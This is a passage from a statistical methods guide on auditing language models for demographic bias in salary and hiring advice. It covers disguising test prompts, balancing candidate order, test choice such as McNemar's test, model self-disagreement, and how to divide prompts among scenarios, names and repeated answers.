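The last row contains no demographic comparison, so the 74% shows that offering "a test of fairness" as an option led models to choose it. The open question is more informative, although a model's explanation of a prompt may not match what influenced its answer. When asked the open question about prompts containing a single application, the models never described them as fairness tests. This is reassuring for the salary audit, where the model sees one name at a time, but a prompt that opens with "I'm a Black woman" could still look like a test.

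For side-by-side audits, the usual solution is to give the candidates different applications and rotate the names among them. This disguises the purpose but adds noise, which can itself look like bias. Lukk's dollar figures average the absolute size of each model's gap, which is rarely zero even for an unbiased model, so some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran's last set of prompts draws all four names from one group, so comparing arbitrary subgroups of those names shows how large a gap the design produces by chance.

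### Order and balance

Models also respond to the order of the candidates. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first candidate gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The order effect is at least comparable to the demographic effects, but the difference between it and the largest of them is not statistically significant.

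An effect of this size can easily create a false gap. If White names came first in 40% of lists and Asian names in 10%, the order alone would put Asian names about 0.033 positions behind, half the gap that Lukk reported. The solution is to rotate the candidates so that every group appears equally often in every position and with every application. Four lists are enough for four groups and four applications (numbered 1 to 4):

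| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| List B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| List C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| List D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in each position and once with each application. This arrangement is a Graeco-Latin square, and both studies used versions of it for their disguised prompts.

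The order of answer options matters too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, ran three bias benchmarks on 12 models, most of them built to return a choice with a probability instead of text. Swapping the order of two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. In another test, they asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. In the most extreme case, the probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model was answering "yes" regardless of content, so an auditor who used only one order would have concluded that it was either perfect or almost always wrong.

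A "can't tell" option can hide a model's preferences, much as a tie can. One commercial model chose it for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but the probabilities it assigned to the other options still favoured the stereotype. Auditors should therefore run every question with its options in both orders, and include a neutral option only if the deployed product has one.

Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up shows how easily a design can become unbalanced. They reworded the instructions and repeated the hiring ratings on a subset of prompts. With one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names averaged 3.43. This is an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations for Black names, while the main experiment had found none.

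The cause was the schedule that paired names with applications. It moved through the two lists in steps that shared a common factor, so each application was paired with only certain names, and Black names appeared on weaker applications more often. Under the original instructions, the applications shown with Black names had averaged 2.96 and those shown with White names 3.39, so nearly the whole gap existed before the wording changed. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to −0.01. In a new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effect was +0.01.

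A table of prompt counts by scenario and group would have revealed the problem before the first request, because the counts in each row would have been unequal. A larger sample would only have made the estimate of the false gap more precise. Auditors should make this table for the full audit and for every subset they analyse.

### Applicants who are too weak or too strong

A name can change a decision only if the decision was close. Suppose a name lowers a model's assessment of an applicant by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts about half of such applicants, the acceptance rate falls by about 4 percentage points. If it accepts 98% of them, the rate falls by only 0.5 points, and detecting the difference takes about five times as many answers. This is a ceiling effect, and a similar floor effect occurs when the model rejects nearly everyone. Ratings have the same problem,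 because an applicant who scores 5 out of 5 under one name cannot score higher under another.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, changing the name seems to have altered almost none of the yes-or-no decisions. Each group received 600 decisions, and the standard error of the Black–White gap is only 0.167 percentage points, or one decision in 600. That is about what one would expect if changing the name had altered a single decision. The models accepted 56% of applications overall, close to an even split, but most of the 12 applications were probably clear acceptances or clear rejections for each model. The narrow confidence interval therefore shows little about borderline candidates. An auditor can avoid this problem by piloting the scenarios without names and keeping plenty that the model accepts between 20% and 80% of the time.

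Heckman and Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection to testing at one level of quality. As Neumark explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, their argument applies even when employers think that two groups are equally good on average. Employers see a résumé but not everything that affects how well someone will work. If they believe that these hidden qualities vary more among White applicants, they will think a White applicant with a weak résumé is more likely to be exceptional enough to hire than an equally weak applicant from the other group. A strong résumé puts the White applicant at a disadvantage instead, because the main risk is then that the applicant is unusually bad.

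The table shows the hiring rates if the hidden qualities have a standard deviation of 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, the same ratio as in Neumark's simulations.

| Résumé quality | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the hiring standard | 25% | 16% |
| At the standard | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above the standard | 75% | 84% |

Although the employer applies the same standard to everyone, a study using only weak résumés would find a 9-point gap against Black applicants, and one using only strong résumés would find a 9-point gap in their favour. The same mechanism can also cancel out a real penalty.

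Neumark's remedy is to vary the quality of the résumés. If hidden qualities vary more in one group, a better résumé has less effect on that group's chance of being hired. In a probit model, which assumes that the hidden qualities follow a bell curve, the effect of résumé quality is *β*/*σ*, where *β* is the value the employer places on quality and *σ* is the standard deviation of the hidden qualities. If *β* is the same for both groups, then

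$$\frac{\text{effect for White applicants}}{\text{effect for Black applicants}} = \frac{\beta/\sigma_W}{\beta/\sigma_B} = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_W}$$

The ratio allows the researcher to separate a difference in variability from a difference in how employers value the two groups.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both better and worse résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. After the correction, the estimated part of the gap due to how employers valued the applicants was between 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points, depending on the specification, compared with 3.0 points in the ordinary analysis. But the corrected estimate had a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for the ordinary one. Matching the ordinary estimate's precision would take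 roughly 40 times as many résumés.

The method also assumes that employers reward the same qualification equally in both groups, but unequal rewards may be part of the discrimination. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to ten earlier studies. The housing results were robust to the correction, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign. Some of those estimates may have lost significance only because the correction makes them much less precise.

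The objection concerns decisions with a pass mark, so it matters a great deal for an audit of a model that accepts or rejects applicants, but little for the salary audit, where the outcome is a dollar amount. An accept-or-reject audit should include weak, borderline and strong applications in about the proportions the tool will receive, and report the gap at each level. If the gap changes direction with application quality, applicants at different levels face opposite gaps, which a single average would hide. Neumark's correction is worth adding when the auditor needs to know why the gap exists and can run the extra prompts.

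### Settings that match the deployed product

An audit's results apply to a model with particular settings, and users may never encounter the settings most convenient for research. Both Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, set the temperature to 0 and turned off reasoning wherever they could.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. If the probability of "yes" is 62% for one name and 60% for another, it will say "yes" to both, and the gap disappears. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it will say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and a 2-point gap becomes 100 points. Averaging over many scenarios reduces these distortions, but an auditor can avoid them by using the product's own temperature and drawing several answers.

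The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a careers adviser. Neither study varied it, but Lukk varied the instructions for dividing the money. Under the basic wording, people whose hardship had an outside cause typically received $165 more than people who had caused their own. Telling the models to consider who would benefit most increased the difference to $280, and telling them to consider who was most deserving increased it to $381. These differences concern the cause of hardship, not race. Vohra and Ravikiran's milder rewordings had no detectable effect on the racial gap. Still, a system prompt that defines what counts as a good answer could plausibly change how much a name affects the answer.

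Reasoning may matter as well. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The two intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. They also had models submit decisions by calling a software function, as they would inside an automated hiring system. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that this changed nothing, but the interval for the gap in acceptances ran from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. That range includes a gap of 2 points, like the one Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

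For the salary audit, the auditor should copy the chatbot's system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and leave web search on if users have it. Search results can change from hour to hour, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The auditor should therefore send the two prompts in each pair close together, in random order, and record the exact model version. The instruction to reply with a single dollar figure is the one deliberate departure from normal use. To check its effect, the auditor can repeat a sample of the pairs without the instruction and extract the figure from the model's ordinary answer.

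## Calculating the number of pairs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a $1,200 gap, the salary audit needs a standard error of at most $429. The number of pairs this takes depends on how much the answers vary, and the calculation differs for dollar amounts and yes-or-no answers. For simplicity, the formulas below assume that every pair uses a new job offer and new names, so that the pairs are independent. Most real audits reuse scenarios and names, which makes their answers less informative than the formulas assume.

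### Dollar amounts

For each pair, the auditor subtracts one recommended salary from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation *SD*, the average of *n* of them has a standard error of *SD*/√*n*. The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 times that, so solving for *n* gives

$$n = 7.85 \times \left(\frac{SD}{\text{difference}}\right)^2$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of $6,000, which is five times the $1,200 threshold, the audit needs 7.85 × 25, or about 196 pairs. That is 392 prompts. If the model refuses or gives a range in 5% of pairs, the auditor should send 206 pairs to end up with 196.

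A threshold of $600 would require 785 pairs, and a threshold of $2,400 would require 49. Raising the power from 80% to 90% would increase the number of pairs from 196 to 263. With 196 pairs, the audit has only a 29% chance of detecting a true gap of $600, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence against a gap of that size. Assuming the correlation of 0.95 used in the previous section, the auditor would need about 3,900 prompts per group without pairing.

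A standard deviation of $6,000 does not imply that names have large effects, since it includes the randomness in both answers.

With 196 pairs, an ordinary paired *t*-test is usually accurate even if the model rounds its figures. For smaller audits, a sign-flip permutation test makes fewer assumptions. If the names make no difference, each pair's gap could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average gap is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, chose this test for a fairness protocol for Iraq, which they published before running any model. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. He warns against bootstrap confidence intervals, a popular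 method that resamples the data, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Yes-or-no answers and McNemar's test

Suppose a model decides whether to invite applicants to an interview. A pair in which both applicants get the same answer adds equally to both groups' totals, so the gap between the groups comes entirely from discordant pairs, in which the applicants get different answers. If the model favours the White name in *b* of the *n* pairs and the Black name in *c*, the gap in interview rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

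McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares *b* with *c*. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, if the name has no effect, each discordant pair is a fair coin toss between the two directions. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and the result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction. In the 2004 résumé experiment, 111 advertisements favoured the white applicants and 46 the African-American ones. Treating each advertisement as a pair gives *z* = 65/√157, or about 5.2.

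The sample size depends on the discordant share *π*, the proportion of pairs that are discordant, and on the difference *δ* that the auditor wants to detect. Score each pair +1 if it favours one group, −1 if it favours the other and 0 if the answers match. The average score is the gap. The scores have a variance of *π* if there is no true gap and *π* − *δ*² if the gap is *δ*. For 80% power, *δ* has to equal 1.96 standard errors calculated with the first variance plus 0.84 standard errors calculated with the second. Solving for *n* gives

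$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\pi} + 0.84\sqrt{\pi-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

The manual for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics program Stata, gives the same power equation and credits the method to a 1987 paper by Connor. When *δ* is small, the required number of pairs is close to 7.85 × *π*/*δ*². The table shows the required number of pairs, with an unpaired design for comparison.

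| Design | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, 5% discordant | 155 | 980 | 3,920 |
| Pairs, 10% discordant | 312 | 1,960 | 7,850 |
| Pairs, 20% discordant | 626 | 3,920 | 15,700 |
| Unpaired, half of answers "yes" (per group) | 1,570 | 9,800 | 39,200 |

With 1,960 pairs and a discordant share of 10%, the auditor can expect 196 discordant pairs. A true gap of 2 points would split them about 118 to 78, which gives a *z* of 2.80.

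Pairing reduces the required sample size by a factor of five in this example, because two unrelated answers that are each "yes" half the time disagree in 50% of cases, while the paired answers disagree in only 10%. At that base rate, 10% disagreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between the paired answers. Power rises with this correlation. In an example from Stata's manual, a survey asks 100 people how they voted in two elections. If one party's support falls from 53% to 43%, the survey's power is 35% when the correlation between a person's two votes is 0.2, and 87% when it is 0.8.

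An audit's power therefore depends on the share of pairs that are discordant as well as the total number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the minimum detectable difference is about 2 points if 5% of the pairs are discordant and about 4 points if 20% are. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between video-analysis systems. With the same number of test questions, a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first technique changed fewer answers.

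Auditors should also check whether their software's power calculation accounts for pairing. The standard calculation in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a package for comparing language models, treats the two sets of answers as unpaired. For a 2-point gap at a 50% base rate, it would give about 9,800 prompts per group even if 1,960 pairs were enough. The package also offers a simulation that allows for correlated answers. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) provides sample-size methods for audits that vary several cues at once, such as race, gender and income, which the paired and unpaired formulas don't cover.

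Even with a low discordant share, an audit can need more pairs overall. The low share may mean that most decisions are too clear-cut for a name to change, which also shrinks the gap, and the required number of pairs varies inversely with the square of the gap.

All these calculations depend on the discordant share, which nobody knows before the audit. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warn about this problem in audits of employers in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*. The problem is smaller for auditors of language models, who can measure much of the discordant share in advance by sending the same prompt twice.

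### How often models disagree with themselves

The self-disagreement rate is how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is sent again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for medical decisions in *Instability Floors*. They had models work through each of 16 invented cases in stages, from triage to prescribing and referral. They repeated the whole process unchanged up to ten times, then compared every run with every other run on six yes-or-no outcomes.

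For Claude Haiku 4.5, 374 of 4,320 comparisons differed, a self-disagreement rate of 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for the decision to send the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for the decision to urge caution with controlled substances. The researchers had given the model no criteria for the second decision, so some of the disagreement may reflect an unclear question. An auditor who finds a high rate should check the wording before increasing the sample size.

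The table shows the rates for all six models. The last column shows the number of pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap if the discordant share equals the self-disagreement rate.

| Model | Self-disagreement rate | Pairs for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 490 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 1,310 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 1,700 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 1,860 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 4,220 |
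| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 4,650 |

The required sample varies by a factor of more than nine, and model size does not predict it, since the lowest and highest rates both come from models with about 4 billion parameters. These exact rates probably won't carry over to other audits. With only 16 cases, the 95% interval for Haiku runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. Disagreements at an early stage can also cause later ones, which would not happen in a single-question audit.

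### Why an audit has to test direction

Some audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when only the cue changes. This is the same as the discordant share. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that comparing it with the self-disagreement rate is a very weak test for bias.

Suppose the model says "yes" with probability *p*₁ under one name and *p*₂ under the other. Two draws under the first name disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), since either draw could be the "yes". One draw under each name disagrees with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Rearranging that expression gives

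$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{2p_1(1-p_1) + 2p_2(1-p_2)}{2} + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The first term is the average of the two self-disagreement rates, and the second is the square of the name's effect. If the name changes the probability from 50% to 60%, the self-disagreement rates are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The flip rate is 50%, so a 10-point effect, which would be a serious disparity in most settings, raises the flip rate by 1 point.

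Detecting that 1-point rise would take about 19,600 pairs, even if the auditor knew the self-disagreement rates exactly. McNemar's test would need about 390 pairs to detect the same effect, because it uses the direction of each flip. If the name has no effect, flips are equally likely in either direction. In this example, the model favours the second name in 30% of pairs and the first in 20%.

Measuring self-disagreement under only one of the names can be misleading. If the probability of a given answer is 60% for White names and 70% for Black names, answers to the White-named prompts disagree with one another 48% of the time, while the flip rate between the groups is 46%. The model would appear more consistent across races than among White names, despite the 10-point gap.

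Bellibatlu and colleagues also simulated audits based on Haiku's answers. When they shifted the probabilities by 10 points in the same direction for every case, the flip rate was about 12.2%, compared with 11.5% expected from self-disagreement alone. McNemar's test detected the effect in 44% of simulated audits with 100 cases and 94% of those with 300. When they raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the flip rate was almost as high, but the test was significant in at most about 5% of audits. A test of direction therefore misses effects that cancel out, like the gender gaps that varied across companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. An auditor has to draw several answers to each prompt and examine the scenarios separately to find such effects.

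### Temperature, seeds and majority votes

Auditors can reduce the number of pairs they need by making the answers less random, for example by setting the temperature to 0. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four models on their own computer, the self-disagreement rate fell to zero for three of them and to 2.7% for Phi-3 mini. The rate was still 2.3% for gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through an online service. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations.

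But temperature 0 can also hide or exaggerate a gap, as the previous section explained, and some newer models don't allow it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling settings as removed, and Anthropic's notice, quoted in the support thread *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, says that setting any temperature other than the default returns an error.

Using the same random seed for both prompts in a pair reduces noise without changing the product. The seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 62% for one name and 60% for the other, and picks its answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 100. With separate draws, the two answers differ 47.6% of the time, so detecting the 2-point gap takes about 9,300 pairs. If both prompts use the same random number, the answers differ only when it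 falls between 60 and 62. That happens 2% of the time, and the "yes" always goes to the same name, so 390 pairs are enough.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues used this method to compare models on benchmarks and needed up to 75% fewer samples (*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, 2025). They did not test it on paired prompts, but the same logic applies. It should work best for one-word answers, because two longer answers that diverge early will use the later random numbers for different words. Each pair needs its own seed so that the pairs stay independent.

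To share seeds reliably, the auditor has to run the model on a computer they control. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says only that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed and other settings match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says that some variation is not uncommon even then. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the setting is deprecated in one of OpenAI's interfaces and missing from another.

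Majority voting works with any model. The auditor sends each prompt five times and records the most common answer. This lowered Haiku's self-disagreement rate from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). But each pair then takes ten prompts instead of two, so the total number of prompts would roughly triple even though the audit needs fewer pairs.

Majority voting also changes the gap between groups. If the probability of "yes" is 50% for one group and 55% for the other, the majority of five answers is "yes" 50% and 59% of the time, so a 5-point gap becomes 9 points. If the probabilities are 5% and 10%, the majority is almost always "no" for both groups and the gap shrinks to 0.7 points. Unless the deployed product uses majority voting, an auditor who has five answers should record the share that were "yes", which reduces the noise and leaves the average gap unchanged.

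### Rare outcomes

Rare harms need large samples however consistent the model is. Suppose 0.1% of answers to one group contain a harmful stereotype, compared with 0.2% for the other. The formula for two separate groups gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0.998)}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

prompts per group. The auditor can expect about 24 harmful answers in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a doubling always takes about this many harmful answers, so if the rates were ten times lower, the audit would need ten times as many prompts. Detecting an increase of half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, would take about 78,000 prompts per group.

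Pairing may not help much here. If harmful answers occur at random, both answers in a pair will rarely be harmful, and the auditor still needs about 23,500 pairs. In the best case, every prompt that produces a harmful answer for the first group also produces one for the second, and the auditor needs only about 7,850 pairs.

These figures assume a perfect scorer. With the 1% false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity from the earlier example, the audit would need more than 200,000 answers per group. Only very large audits, like the one by Eloundou and colleagues, can investigate harms this rare.

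A smaller audit can focus on tasks where the harm is more common. If 1% of stories written for one group and 2% for the other contain stereotypes, about 2,300 prompts per group are enough to detect the difference. The result then applies only to stories, not to all chats. The audit can also replace the yes-or-no outcome with a graded one, such as how strongly each answer relies on a stereotype, if the scorer can grade reliably.

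### The smallest possible p-value

The usual McNemar's test relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when there are few discordant pairs. The exact version instead treats each discordant pair as a fair coin toss. Its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which occurs when all *k* discordant pairs favour the same group. With five discordant pairs, that minimum is 0.0625, so the exact test cannot reach p < 0.05 even if the audit contains 10,000 pairs in total.

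| Discordant pairs, all in one direction | Exact test | Mid-p test | Bell-curve test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

The mid-p test subtracts half the probability of the observed result from each tail, which makes it less strict than the exact test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the tests in 9,595 situations with no true difference. The exact test produced false positives in at most 3.7% of samples, well below the permitted 5%, which reduces its power. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%. The bell-curve test exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, by at most 0.4 percentage points. To detect a 25-percentage-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

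Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test over the exact one, which is sensible for most audits. But choosing a test after seeing five discordant pairs would let the auditor choose whether the result is significant, so the auditor has to name the test in the plan beforehand. The auditor should also record there whether the software applies a continuity correction, which makes the bell-curve test about as strict as the exact one. Chandrahas's package switches from the exact test to the corrected one at 25 discordant pairs, so it is conservative at every sample size.

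Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated how one-sided the discordant pairs would have to be for the exact test to reach 80% power. With six, the minimum number, the true split has to be 96 to 4, because all six must favor the same group. More pairs allow a less extreme split, which has to be 84 to 16 with 15 pairs and 77 to 23 with 25. They had planned to use 30 pairs in total to test whether models refuse requests about some Iraqi groups more often than others, but raised this to 50 after seeing the results. If 30% of the 50 pairs are discordant, the test can detect a gap in refusal rates of about 20 percentage points. They acknowledge that it will find only strong asymmetries.

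Bellibatlu and colleagues' own demographic pilot had too few cases. It used four, each with six outcomes. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, instead of a privately insured White man, changed 6 of the 24 answers. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5 of 24. Without that comparison, the 6 changes could have looked like evidence of bias. For any one outcome, four cases can produce at most four discordant pairs, so the exact test could not give a p-value below 0.125. The researchers also found that they had reworded one of the original prompts, and they drew no conclusion about bias.

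### Running a pilot

Auditors can use a pilot to estimate the standard deviation or discordant share used in the formulas. The pilot should use the same settings as the main audit and many different scenarios, because a few can be unrepresentative. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated Haiku's self-disagreement rate at 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from 16. An auditor aiming for 25 discordant pairs would have planned 184 pairs based on the first estimate and 289 based on the second.

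If the differences in 30 pilot pairs from the salary audit have a standard deviation of $6,000, the 95% interval for the required sample runs from about 124 to 355 pairs. With the same standard deviation, a pilot of 100 pairs narrows the interval to between 151 and 265. Planning for the upper end adds little expense when each answer is cheap. A discordant share is harder to estimate precisely. If 10 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the true share could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so detecting a 2-point gap could take between 1,100 and 3,400 pairs.

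Earlier results can supplement a small pilot. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated how often two models would disagree by looking at models already on a public leaderboard. Similarly, an auditor testing a chatbot could start from the discordant share in an audit of its previous version.

Auditors should not use the pilot to estimate the gap itself. With 30 pairs, the 95% interval around the average gap would extend about $2,150 in each direction, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. Auditors should still base the number of pairs on the $1,200 threshold.

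The auditor can also update the sample size partway through the audit. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a method for clinical trials in which researchers re-estimate the discordant share from the first patients but keep the assumed treatment effect fixed. In a bias audit, a colleague could count the discordant pairs without revealing which group they favoured. Stopping or continuing because of the gap's size or direction would raise the risk of a false positive, as repeated checks for significance do.

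### Simulating the audit

A simulation can include features that the formulas leave out, such as rounded salaries and missing answers. For the salary audit, it takes six steps:

1. Subtract the average pilot difference from each pilot difference. This leaves data with a realistic spread and no gap.
2. Draw 196 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, and add a gap that averages $1,200.
3. Run the test planned for the real audit and record whether the p-value is below 0.05.
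4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 5,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to within about 1 percentage point.
5. Change the number of pairs until the power reaches 80%.
6. Run the simulation again without adding a gap. About 5% of results should be significant, and a much higher share means that the test or the code is faulty.

The number of pairs needed depends on how the auditor adds the gap in step 2. Adding $1,200 to every difference gives 196 pairs, the same as the formula. But if the model rounds its advice, the gap varies from pair to pair, as in the earlier example where 24% of pairs differed by $5,000. Power with 196 pairs then falls to about 75%, and the audit needs about 221 pairs to reach 80%.

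For yes-or-no answers, the auditor samples several answers to each prompt in the pilot to estimate its probability of "yes". The simulation then picks scenarios at random, shifts the probability for one group by the smallest difference that matters, and draws one answer for each name. Bellibatlu and colleagues built their simulation this way. Both a constant shift and one that varies between scenarios are worth trying, because a shift that affects only borderline cases can require a different sample size.

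The simulation should match the rest of the plan, including the expected share of failed pairs and the stricter significance threshold needed for comparing several groups. If the audit reuses job offers and names, the simulation has to draw whole offers and whole names at random. Drawing individual pairs would count 196 answers about a dozen jobs as 196 independent observations.

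## Dividing the prompts among scenarios, names and repeated answers

The 196 pairs from the previous section are enough only if every pair has its own job offer and its own two names. Real audits reuse both, because names that signal race well are scarce and realistic job offers take time to write. An auditor with a budget of 4,000 model calls therefore has to decide how to divide them among offers, names and repeated draws. One design uses 10 offers, two names per group and 100 draws of each prompt. Another uses 100 offers, 20 names per group and one draw of each prompt. Both use the whole budget, but the second can detect a gap one third as large as the first can.

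### Scenarios and names as samples

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on words. A researcher who compares memory for two kinds of word has sampled both people and words. The usual analysis averaged each person's results over the words and tested whether the difference held across people. A significant result then suggests that other people would respond in the same way to these words, but not that the difference would hold for other words. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, named the mistake of generalizing from such a result to other words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, described the same problem in experiments that show people photographs of Black and White faces, which are also a sample of the faces the researchers might have used.

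*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one of the two samples could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of at least 50%.

Wells and Windschitl (1999) call the remedy stimulus sampling, which means using several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ. In a bias audit, the instances are job offers and names. Names within a group differ, as shown in the section on names.

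### The variance of the estimated gap

Suppose an audit sends every one of *S* scenarios with every one of *N* names per group, and draws *R* answers to each prompt. That takes 2*SNR* calls. The variance of the estimated gap, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{SNR}$$

The first term comes from variation in the gap across scenarios. Differences in pay between jobs cancel out in a crossed design, but the gap may be wide for accountants and absent for nurses. The true gap has standard deviation *τ* across scenarios, and averaging over *S* scenarios divides *τ*² by *S*.

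The second term comes from the names. Within a group, some names get higher figures than others across all the offers, with a standard deviation of *σ*. Each group's average is taken over *N* names, so this variation adds *σ*²/*N* to the average's variance. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so the term is 2*σ*²/*N*. The third term, 2*ε*²/(*SNR*), comes from the randomness in the model's answers and is derived in the same way. Repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of *ε*, and each group has *SNR* answers.

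Only the third term contains *R*, so extra draws cannot reduce the other two. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the same formula for an experiment in which every participant judges the same White and Black faces. Here, scenarios replace participants and names replace faces.

The salary audit example uses *τ* = $3,000, *σ* = $500 and *ε* = $3,640. With *τ* at $3,000, the gap varies a lot between jobs. If the average gap were $1,200 in favour of White names, the gap would still favour Black names in about a third of jobs. The table shows the two ways of dividing the 4,000 calls.

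| | 10 offers, 2 names, 100 draws | 100 offers, 20 names, 1 draw |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from offers | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| Variance from names | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Variance from draws | 13,250 | 13,250 |
| Standard error | $1,079 | $358 |
| Minimum detectable difference | $3,020 | $1,000 |

The draws contribute the same tiny amount in both audits, because each collects 2,000 answers per group. For a true gap of $1,200, the second audit has a power of about 92% and the first about 20%. Even 20% is an overestimate, because the factor 2.80 is accurate only with enough offers and names to estimate the standard error well. With ten offers and two names per group, the factor is nearer 3.1, which raises the minimum detectable difference to roughly $3,300.

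An auditor who treats the 2,000 pairs as independent will calculate a minimum detectable difference that is much too small. The three sources of variation together give the paired differences a standard deviation of $6,000, as in the previous section, because 3,000² + 2 × 500² + 2 × 3,640² is about 6,000². Dividing by √2,000 gives a standard error of $134 and an apparent minimum detectable difference of about $380. If the true average gap were zero, an auditor using that standard error would still report a significant gap about 81% of the time with the first design and 46% of the time with the second.

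### Which number to increase

With ten offers and two names per group, the minimum detectable difference falls over the first few draws of each prompt and then barely changes. It is $4,400 with one draw of each prompt, which takes 40 calls, $3,170 with ten draws and $3,020 with 100. With unlimited draws it would be $3,000.

Judd and colleagues describe this as a ceiling on power. When one of the two samples is small, enlarging the other raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They cite an analysis of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. The salary audit needs at least 49 offers, however many names and draws it uses, because with fewer offers *τ*²/*S* alone would push the minimum detectable difference above $1,200.

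With 100 offers, 20 names per group and one draw, the detectable gap is about $1,000. Doubling the offers lowers it to $780, compared with $920 for doubling the names or $980 for doubling the draws. Each of these changes adds 4,000 calls. If the auditor only needs to detect a gap of $1,200, 100 offers with nine names per group and one draw are enough, for a total of 1,800 calls.

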